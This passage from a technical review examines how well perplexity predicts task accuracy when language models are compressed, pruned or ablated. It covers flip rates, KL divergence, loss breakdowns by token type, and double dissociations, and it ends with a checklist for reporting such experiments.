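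Xu's second explanation is adversarial filtering, which means removing questions or answers that a simple model could get right from superficial clues. She marks only WinoGrande as filtered, and it has a lower correlation than the other benchmarks scored on whole answers. But HellaSwag's wrong endings were also chosen by adversarial filtering, to fool the models of the time, and HellaSwag has the highest correlation of all. The methods differ, so WinoGrande's kind of filtering might still lower the correlation, but the table has only one example of each kind, which isn't enough to show that it does.

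The third explanation is that benchmarks test different kinds of ability. Xu suggests that perplexity correlates most closely with accuracy on tasks where the right answer is the most natural continuation, and less closely on tasks where a wrong answer reads just as well. This fits the order of the first four benchmarks and is plausible for WinoGrande, where both options usually make a grammatical sentence. The explanation is hard to test unless someone rates how natural the answers sound without knowing the correlations.

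The correlations also need some caution. If they combine models of different sizes, they partly reflect that larger models have lower perplexity and higher accuracy, with or without compression. That would make perplexity look more useful than it is for choosing between compressed versions of the same model. They are also Pearson correlations, which measure how close the points are to a straight line. A few broken models with perplexities in the thousands can dominate such a correlation, so using the logarithm of perplexity or a rank correlation could give quite different numbers.

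Xu also tried to use the weights alone to predict the damage. Her best predictor was the share of the weights that remain, multiplied by the matrices' average stable rank. The stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest one. For example, a matrix with singular values of 3, 1 and 1 has a stable rank of 11/9, or about 1.2, while three equal singular values give 3.

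She tested each formula by fitting it to all but one of the compressed models and predicting the result for the one left out, repeating this for every model. Across all types of layer, the best predictions had a correlation with the actual results of 0.77 for accuracy but only 0.09 for perplexity. When she treated attention and feed-forward layers separately, the best correlations were much closer, at 0.89 for accuracy and 0.74 for perplexity. These correlations are probably too high, because they come from the best of more than 60 formulas. They are some evidence that perplexity and accuracy follow different patterns under compression, but finding out how different would require a new set of models.

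### Classification and numerical questions in finance

A comparison on financial tasks gives a clearer example of perplexity working for one kind of task and failing for another. Ye, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Damage Predicts Recovery*, compressed the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B with six methods. Four of them use quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits, and the other two, SparseGPT and Wanda, delete half of the weights. The table gives perplexity on WikiText and the average drop in score on five classification tasks and four sets of mostly numerical questions. The intact model had a perplexity of 7.22:

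| Method | Perplexity | Drop in classification (points) | Drop in numerical questions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothQuant | 7.33 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| GPTQ | 7.49 | 0.7 | 5.5 |
| AWQ | 7.62 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Round-to-nearest | 7.96 | 3.7 | 5.1 |
| SparseGPT | 9.57 | 13.6 | 18.3 |
| Wanda | 18.17 | 18.9 | 40.8 |

Perplexity ranks all six methods correctly for classification. Ye and colleagues correctly conclude that it does not for numerical questions, but the whole disagreement comes from GPTQ, which ranks second by perplexity and fourth by accuracy. The rank correlation between perplexity and the drop in accuracy is still 0.83. GPTQ lost only 0.4 points more accuracy than round-to-nearest on about 5,200 questions, which could easily be chance. The 3.8 points by which it trails AWQ are more convincing. On FinQA, which requires calculations from financial reports, GPTQ lowered accuracy from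 43.9% to 36.9%, while AWQ scored 45.8%.

GPTQ's low perplexity may also be partly a result of calibrating on WikiText. Ye and colleagues calibrated the compression methods on WikiText and measured perplexity on other passages from it. GPTQ uses the calibration text to adjust the weights, whereas AWQ uses it only to set scaling factors and round-to-nearest doesn't use it at all, so GPTQ had the best chance to fit WikiText in particular. Measuring perplexity on C4 as well would show whether GPTQ still has lower perplexity than AWQ.

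The perfect order for classification holds for the average over five tasks but not for each task. On Headlines, a set of yes/no questions about gold market news, the intact model scored 67.9, the model pruned with Wanda 41.9, and the one pruned with SparseGPT 23.7, although SparseGPT gave a much lower perplexity than Wanda. These are F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms, weighted by how common each answer is. A model that always gave the more common answer would score about 54. Both pruned models probably drifted towards the less common answer, so this may be the same problem as with BoolQ.

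As in Song and colleagues' study, the scoring method changed with the type of task. Ye and colleagues scored the classification tasks from the probabilities of the labels, but for the numerical questions the model wrote out its answer and another language model judged it. The intact models reached the limit of 2,048 tokens on fewer than 4% of these questions. The most heavily damaged pruned model reached it on about 45%, repeating itself or straying from the question without giving a final answer. Some of the apparent loss of numerical ability therefore comes from the model failing to finish its answers.

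Asking the same numerical questions with a list of possible answers would show how much of the drop in accuracy comes from answers that never end rather than wrong answers. The distinction matters little to someone who wants to use the compressed model, because both are useless, but it matters a lot to someone who wants to know which ability the removed weights supported.

### Agreement over large differences in damage

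Perplexity and task accuracy agree better when some of the models being compared are much more damaged than others, as in the other results from Yun and colleagues. They removed two different numbers of blocks from each of five models, using their own method and three earlier ones, none of which chose blocks by perplexity. In eight of the ten comparisons, the method with the lowest perplexity also had the highest accuracy. In the other two, its accuracy was within a point of the highest.

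On Qwen3-14B with 11 blocks removed, the four methods ranked in the same order by perplexity and by accuracy. Their average perplexities were 37, 277, 1,025 and over 2,000, and their accuracies were 52.8%, 50.5%, 47.6% and 46.5%. However, a more than 50-fold difference in perplexity corresponded to only 6.3 points of accuracy, so a difference between perplexities of 20 and 22 would be a poor reason to expect any difference in accuracy.

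One reason for caution is that Yun and colleagues' own method had the lowest perplexity in all ten comparisons, and they had set its thresholds using these same five models. The agreement therefore shows mainly that one well-tuned method did better by both measures. The agreement would be more informative if the best method had varied across the comparisons.

Perplexity agrees with accuracy here, but not when the same researchers used perplexity to choose the blocks. Selection can explain the difference. Any measure contains some error, and choosing the blocks whose removal gives the lowest perplexity favours sets for which perplexity understates the damage. Suppose that removing any one of a hundred sets of blocks does equal damage to a model's abilities, but the resulting perplexities vary for unrelated reasons. The set with the lowest perplexity will look better than the rest without being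 any better. Perplexity can therefore understate the damage to models pruned by perplexity, even if it is a fair way to compare models pruned by another method.

As mentioned earlier, loss and accuracy collapse together in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, so the two measures agree when a model is badly damaged. Gromov and colleagues found this in seven models with different vocabulary sizes. To compare the models, they divided each loss by the logarithm of the vocabulary size, which is the loss from guessing uniformly among all tokens. A value of 1 means that a model predicts no better than uniform guessing.

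The pruned Qwen3 model with an average perplexity of 54,071 shows that perplexity and accuracy need not collapse together, but the blocks removed from that model were chosen to protect its answers to commonsense questions. When neither measure guides the removal, a complete breakdown in one usually means the other has broken down too. The evidence is much weaker for using one measure in place of the other to choose between models that both still work, especially if the models have to write their answers. Even the detailed work by Shi and colleagues on how accuracy collapses covers mainly multiple-choice questions, and they leave open-ended writing to future research.

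## Finding out what a component does

Neither an increase in perplexity nor a drop in accuracy shows what a component does. If removing a component lowers a model's score on maths problems by 10 points, the model may be getting sums wrong, misreading the questions or failing to finish its answers.

Edits that raise perplexity by similar amounts can have very different effects on what a model can do, so perplexity alone is not enough to tell what the removed weights did. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of choosing what to remove from the weights of OLMo-2 7B to stop it from reciting memorised passages. The three edits raised perplexity on a sample of the Pile from 19.0 to 22.5, 22.8 and 23.6. The intact model could complete almost all of a set of historical quotations word for word, while the edited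 models completed 17.5%, 16.1% and 60.0% of them, respectively.

### Perplexity as a first screen

Measuring the change in perplexity is still a good first step, because it takes little computation and requires no guess about what a component does. Components whose removal raises perplexity clearly more than matched random removals do are the first candidates for closer tests.

A high score justifies studying a component more than a low score justifies ignoring it. The score may be low because another component compensated for the removal, or because the text has few examples of what the component does. A trained behaviour such as refusing harmful requests can also depend on weights that hardly affect perplexity. Screening for a particular skill should therefore use material that requires it as well as general text.

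It also helps to split the documents in half before starting, look for patterns in one half, and check them on the other. With dozens of token types and sources to compare, some will stand out by chance.

### Token types, positions and domains

The average rise in loss is a weighted sum over groups of tokens:

ΔL = w₁ΔL₁ + w₂ΔL₂ + …

where w is a group's share of the tokens and ΔL with the same number is the average rise within that group. Here is an invented breakdown of an increase of 0.030 nats:

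| Tokens | Share of tokens | Rise in loss | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names that have occurred before | 2% | 1.20 | 0.024 |
| Punctuation | 12% | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| Everything else | 86% | 0.006 | 0.005 |

Repeated names make up 2% of the tokens but account for 80% of the increase in loss, which suggests that the component helps the model recall names from earlier in the text. But names are hard to predict, so perhaps any damage would affect them most. To check, one can do the same breakdown for random removals that also raise the average loss by about 0.03 nats. If names account for 80% of those increases too, the pattern isn't evidence that this component has a special role in handling names.

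*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) gives the classic breakdown of loss by token position. It measures how much a model benefits from earlier text by subtracting the average loss at the 50th token from the average loss at the 500th. After an early stage of training, the loss was about 0.4 nats lower at the 500th token than at the 50th in models of many sizes. Removing a component that helps equally at every position doesn't change this difference, however much perplexity rises.

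Olsson and colleagues suspected that the benefit came from induction heads. These attention heads find earlier occurrences of the current token and raise the probability of the token that came next. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of the difference between the two positions.

They also looked at individual tokens in the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, using snapshots of a model from before and after these heads formed. The last piece of "Dursleys", a name that occurs several times, became much easier to predict. But "Potter" became harder to predict at the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. The second result is particularly good evidence of copying from earlier text, which leads to this mistake, because a general improvement would be unlikely to make that token harder to predict.

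Another strength of the study is that it tests for induction heads with random tokens instead of ordinary text. Olsson and colleagues gave the models a random sequence and then repeated it. The sequence has no grammar or meaning, so the models can predict the repeat only by copying. The conclusion is weaker for large models, because the study had no ablations for them and relied mainly on correlations.

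*The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Weilun Xu, 2026) studied the 5% of the unembedding's singular directions with the smallest singular values, in ten models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families. Xu replaced the part of the final vector that lay along these directions with its average, and compared the effect with that of random changes of the same length. The replacement moved the logits less than the random changes did, but raised the loss several times as much on average. So the directions that move the logits least can still matter more than others, unless their singular values are practically zero.

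Documents varied widely around that average. The chosen change altered the predicted probabilities more than the random ones did in only 47 to 68% of documents, depending on the model, and a tenth of the documents accounted for most of the extra loss. To find out what those documents had in common, Xu looked at the two most likely next tokens in each. After "She poured the milk into the", for example, these might be "cup" and "glass". Each token has a vector in the unembedding, and Xu calculated what share of the difference between the two vectors lay along the chosen directions. The share expected by chance was 5%. Groups of documents with an average share below 5% had little or no extra loss, and above that level the extra loss rose.

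This suggests that these directions help the model choose between plausible next tokens. Xu tested this by replacing the part of the vector along these directions with the same part from another document, in which the most likely token was the first document's second choice. In almost every model, this transplant shifted the odds towards that second choice more than random replacements of the same length did. Removing a component shows only that predictions get worse, while the transplant also tested a prediction about which token would become more likely. Xu held the scale of the final normalisation fixed, so the effect is separate from that of the confidence neurons described earlier. The effect also held on code and at earlier positions in almost all cases, though only at the last step of the model, where no later layer can compensate.

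### Changed probabilities and changed answers

Altering a model can change many of its individual predictions while leaving average loss and accuracy the same, so it is worth comparing the original and altered models' outputs directly. Dutta and colleagues distinguish measures of capability, such as perplexity and accuracy, from measures of distance between the two models. For distance, they recommend the KL divergence between the output distributions and the share of "flips", which are answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

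In one study's comparison of six quantization methods, accuracy on seven benchmarks changed by no more than about 2%, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right. When the last blocks of Llama-2-13B were deleted one after another in the same study, flips on MMLU rose almost in proportion to the number of blocks deleted, even while accuracy held. Flips don't include changes from one wrong answer to another, which would have added 20 to 40% on multiple-choice tests.

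Gains nearly balance losses even though there are more ways to be wrong than right. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the gap between the probabilities of the top two options. On MMLU, the gap in Llama-2-70B averaged 0.76 when the model was right and 0.43 when it was wrong, so wrong answers were easier to change. One version with 4-bit weights changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones.

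Suppose a model with these rates starts with 630 right answers out of 1,000. It loses about 32 of them. Of its 370 wrong answers, 49 change, and if 40% of those become right, it gains 20. Accuracy falls by only 1.2 points, but 52 answers have switched between right and wrong. McNemar's test, which Ye and colleagues use to compare compressed models, is suitable for such paired results. It considers only the 52 questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 32 to 20 would occur about 13% of the time. The ablation has clearly changed the model, but it is uncertain whether the change made the model worse.

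Flips alone don't reveal a component's function either, because many occur on questions where the model's top answers were nearly tied and almost any disturbance would change the result. They become informative when they differ from the flips caused by a random removal with a similar KL divergence, for example because most change a right answer to a wrong one or because they are concentrated in chemistry questions.

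Random shifts in the logits raise the average loss by roughly half their variance, according to the earlier formula for the KL divergence. Dutta and colleagues therefore overstate their case when they also argue that symmetric noise in the log-probabilities would leave perplexity unchanged, however large the noise. Their argument is still approximately right for small shifts, because a typical shift of 0.1 nats raises the loss by only 0.005 nats.

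The KL divergence grows with the square of the shifts in the logits, whereas the number of changed top predictions grows roughly in proportion to them. Halving the divergence therefore reduces the number of changed top predictions by only about 30%. For comparisons between corpora or models, Felicio recommends the total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the original and altered models' probabilities. Across all the altered models in the study, the share of tokens with a changed top prediction was typically 1.05 times the total variation. Felicio also compared pairs of results that differed in both model and corpus. The result with more changed top predictions had the smaller KL divergence in 11% of pairs, but the smaller total variation in only 1%.

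Total variation and counts of changes in the top token are therefore better for telling whether a component matters more for novels or for code. Both models should receive the same preceding text at every step, since otherwise one early difference would affect everything after it. The final logits also need full precision. Felicio found that 16-bit logits tied exactly for first place at up to 6% of steps, and a tie can change the top token for no meaningful reason.

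### A varied set of tasks

Merullo and colleagues looked at much more than perplexity for their most selective edits. They first estimated the curvature of the loss along different directions of the weight matrices, averaged over about 20 million tokens. A component that helps with many texts has a high average curvature, while one that helps to recite a single passage has a low average because it matters a lot for that passage but hardly at all elsewhere.

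To compute this for a matrix, they paired every input direction with every output direction and multiplied two averages: the squared input along the first and the squared slope of the loss along the second. In the gate and up-projections of layers 23 to 25, they kept the pairs with the highest curvature until these made up 60% of the total, and removed the rest. By the saliency formula, low-curvature components are ones that a perplexity ranking would tend to put near the bottom. Removing so many together still raised the loss on the Pile by 0.18 nats. Performance on tasks changed as follows:

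| Kind of task | Share of the original score that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Maths with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |

The recitation result is the least surprising, because the researchers had searched for the layers and settings that best suppressed recitation, not for those that affected the other tasks. The two kinds of factual questions are particularly useful to compare. Some of each kind came from TriviaQA, with the relevant Wikipedia page provided for one kind but not the other. If the model could no longer understand the questions or write an answer, it should have failed with the page too.

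Reading the outputs further narrowed down what the component does. On one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original, then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. This is one chosen example, and other outputs differed more. But on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, accuracy fell from 23.4% to 15.8% in maths, while in computer science it went from 26.1% to 26.3%. Most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so guessing gives about 10%, and the model lost more than half of its lead over guessing in maths.

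"Factual recall" was also too broad a label. Accuracy changed by only a few points on common kinds of facts, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% relative to its original level on the rarest kind, the names of companies' chief executives. The experiment doesn't show why arithmetic got worse. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised sums, or that precise calculation may need directions that little else uses.

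Some of the tasks should require the model to write freely. Dutta and colleagues found that two compressed versions of Llama-2-70B stayed within a point of the original on MMLU but scored 7.06 and 7.02 out of ten on a test of written conversation, compared with 7.43 for the original. GPT-4 assigned these scores, so they are somewhat noisy, but a manual reading also found more errors and more ignored instructions in the answers from the compressed versions.

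In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test so far of how individual weight matrices affect a model's free writing. They zeroed between 25% and 100% of the entries in one matrix at a time, in five models with about a billion weights each. The altered models answered 20 prompts, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, checked the answers for 21 symptoms taken from tests for aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage.

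The type of matrix damaged had little effect on how often symptoms appeared. At least one symptom appeared in 59.4% of answers after damage to feed-forward matrices and in 56.8% after damage to attention matrices. The kinds of symptoms differed more consistently. Feed-forward damage led to more answers that were unclear, formulaic or off-topic, while attention damage led to more problems with fluency and word forms. This difference remained when the researchers compared removals that caused similar numbers of symptoms.

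The difference is small, however, with a largest shift of 2.2 percentage points for the feed-forward matrices. The profiles are therefore good evidence that the two types of matrix differ on average, but they are not enough to identify what any one matrix does. Roll and colleagues also report tentative differences within the feed-forward part, with the most symptoms after damage to the down-projection. These differences must come from the partial removals, because deleting all of the gate, all of the up-projection or all of the down-projection has exactly the same effect.

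The prompts matter too. Damage in roughly the last 30% of a model caused almost no symptoms, whereas Song and colleagues found that removing late blocks from larger models greatly reduced accuracy on maths problems. Describing a scene may simply not require what those blocks contribute. (The models and the size of the removals differed as well.)

Simple explanations for a drop in score are worth ruling out, whatever the tasks. For instance, a damaged model may prefer one answer letter, which can look like a lost skill. To prevent this, Ye and colleagues moved the options through every answer letter on several tasks and averaged the scores.

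### Double dissociations

In the experiment by Merullo and colleagues, one removal harmed arithmetic but left logical reasoning almost intact. Psychologists call this a single dissociation. The removed part may be used specifically for arithmetic, or arithmetic may simply be easier to disrupt than logical reasoning.

In a double dissociation, removing component A harms task 1 but not task 2, and removing component B harms task 2 but not task 1. Differences in how fragile the tasks are can't explain this. If damage were a single quantity and more of it always lowered both scores, the removal that gave the lower score on task 1 would also give the lower score on task 2.

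The tables in *Rethinking Layer Redundancy* contain a partial example. Kim and colleagues removed nine blocks from Qwen3-8B, using two search methods that arrived at different sets:

| | HellaSwag | BoolQ | Average perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 74.9% | 86.6% | 15.6 |
| Set found by iterative removal | 51.8% | 85.6% | 967 |
| Set found by Bayesian optimisation | 57.2% | 78.8% | 61 |

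Removing the first set did more harm on HellaSwag, and removing the second did more on BoolQ. Each difference was about seven standard errors. A single scale of damage can't explain both results, and neither can perplexity, which was far higher for the model that did better on BoolQ. But this is not a clean double dissociation, because removing either set did great harm on HellaSwag. The difference on BoolQ may also have little to do with reading comprehension, since pruned models easily drift towards favouring "yes" or "no".

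Even a clean double dissociation doesn't show that a model has a separate part for each task. Roll and colleagues cite 1993 experiments by Plaut and Shallice in which graded damage to a small network without separate modules produced opposite deficits. Two removals can affect different tasks even when most of the components involved serve both.

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes searches for sets of attention heads whose removal makes a model's text resemble one of two types of aphasia, Broca's or Wernicke's. The sets for the two types shared 517 heads over 13 comparisons, about three times the 165 expected by chance. The sets also depended on the task, since heads found with a task about Cinderella rarely produced the same type of aphasia in a task about a sandwich, or the reverse. A claim that a component is used for arithmetic should therefore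 rest on at least two arithmetic tests with different wording and formats, and a claim about factual recall on at least two tests of facts.

### Reading a results table

The following results are invented. Components W to Z are four equal-sized groups of attention heads. The random control consists of 20 other groups of the same size from the same layers, and its row gives the range of their results. The model writes its answers to the arithmetic and fact questions, and the reading test is multiple choice with four options.

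| Removed | Perplexity increase, novels | Perplexity increase, code | Arithmetic | Facts | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (perplexity 20.0) | (perplexity 5.0) | 60% | 55% | 80% |
| Random groups | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.02 to 0.12 | 58–61% | 53–56% | 78–81% |
| W | 0.3 | 0.06 | 59% | 54% | 80% |
| X | 0.3 | 0.05 | 35% | 54% | 79% |
| Y | 2.2 | 0.08 | 59% | 40% | 79% |
| Z | 180 | 60 | 2% | 1% | 26% |

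Removing W did no more harm on these texts and tasks than removing a random group of weights. This doesn't show that W is useless, because other weights may compensate when it is removed, or it may matter for something nobody tested, such as translation.

The model's arithmetic score depends on X, which was not apparent from perplexity on either corpus. The claim that X performs addition is much stronger and would require checking whether the altered model finishes its answers, whether it can still pick the right sum from a list, and whether it fails on bare sums or only on word problems.

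Removing Y raises the loss by 0.10 nats on novels and 0.02 on code, and only the increase on novels is outside the random range. The model also answers fewer factual questions. Perhaps Y helps with names, which are common in both novels and factual answers, but the two effects could have different causes. The next step would be to break down the loss on novels by token type. X and Y form a double dissociation between arithmetic and facts, though with only one test of each.

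When Z's output is set to zero, the model breaks down and its reading score falls to the level of guessing. This result doesn't show what Z does, so one should rerun the tests with the output replaced by its average or shrunk gradually.

The table has 12 task scores for the four components. If the components were no different from random ones and the scores were independent, there would still be about a 44% chance that at least one score was lower than all 20 random results. A score one point below the random range would therefore be weak evidence, but the drops for X and Y are far too large for this to matter.

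A report on such an experiment should state:

- the exact weights removed, what replaced their output, and whether any training followed;
- the texts, the intact model's loss on each, and the change in loss with a confidence interval;
- how the change divides between token types, positions and sources, and whether the researchers chose these groups in advance;
- the KL divergence or total variation, and the number of answers that changed in each direction;
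- the format and scoring of each task, the score expected from guessing, and the share of unfinished answers;
- the results of matched random removals;
- how many components and tasks the researchers tried, including those that showed no effect.
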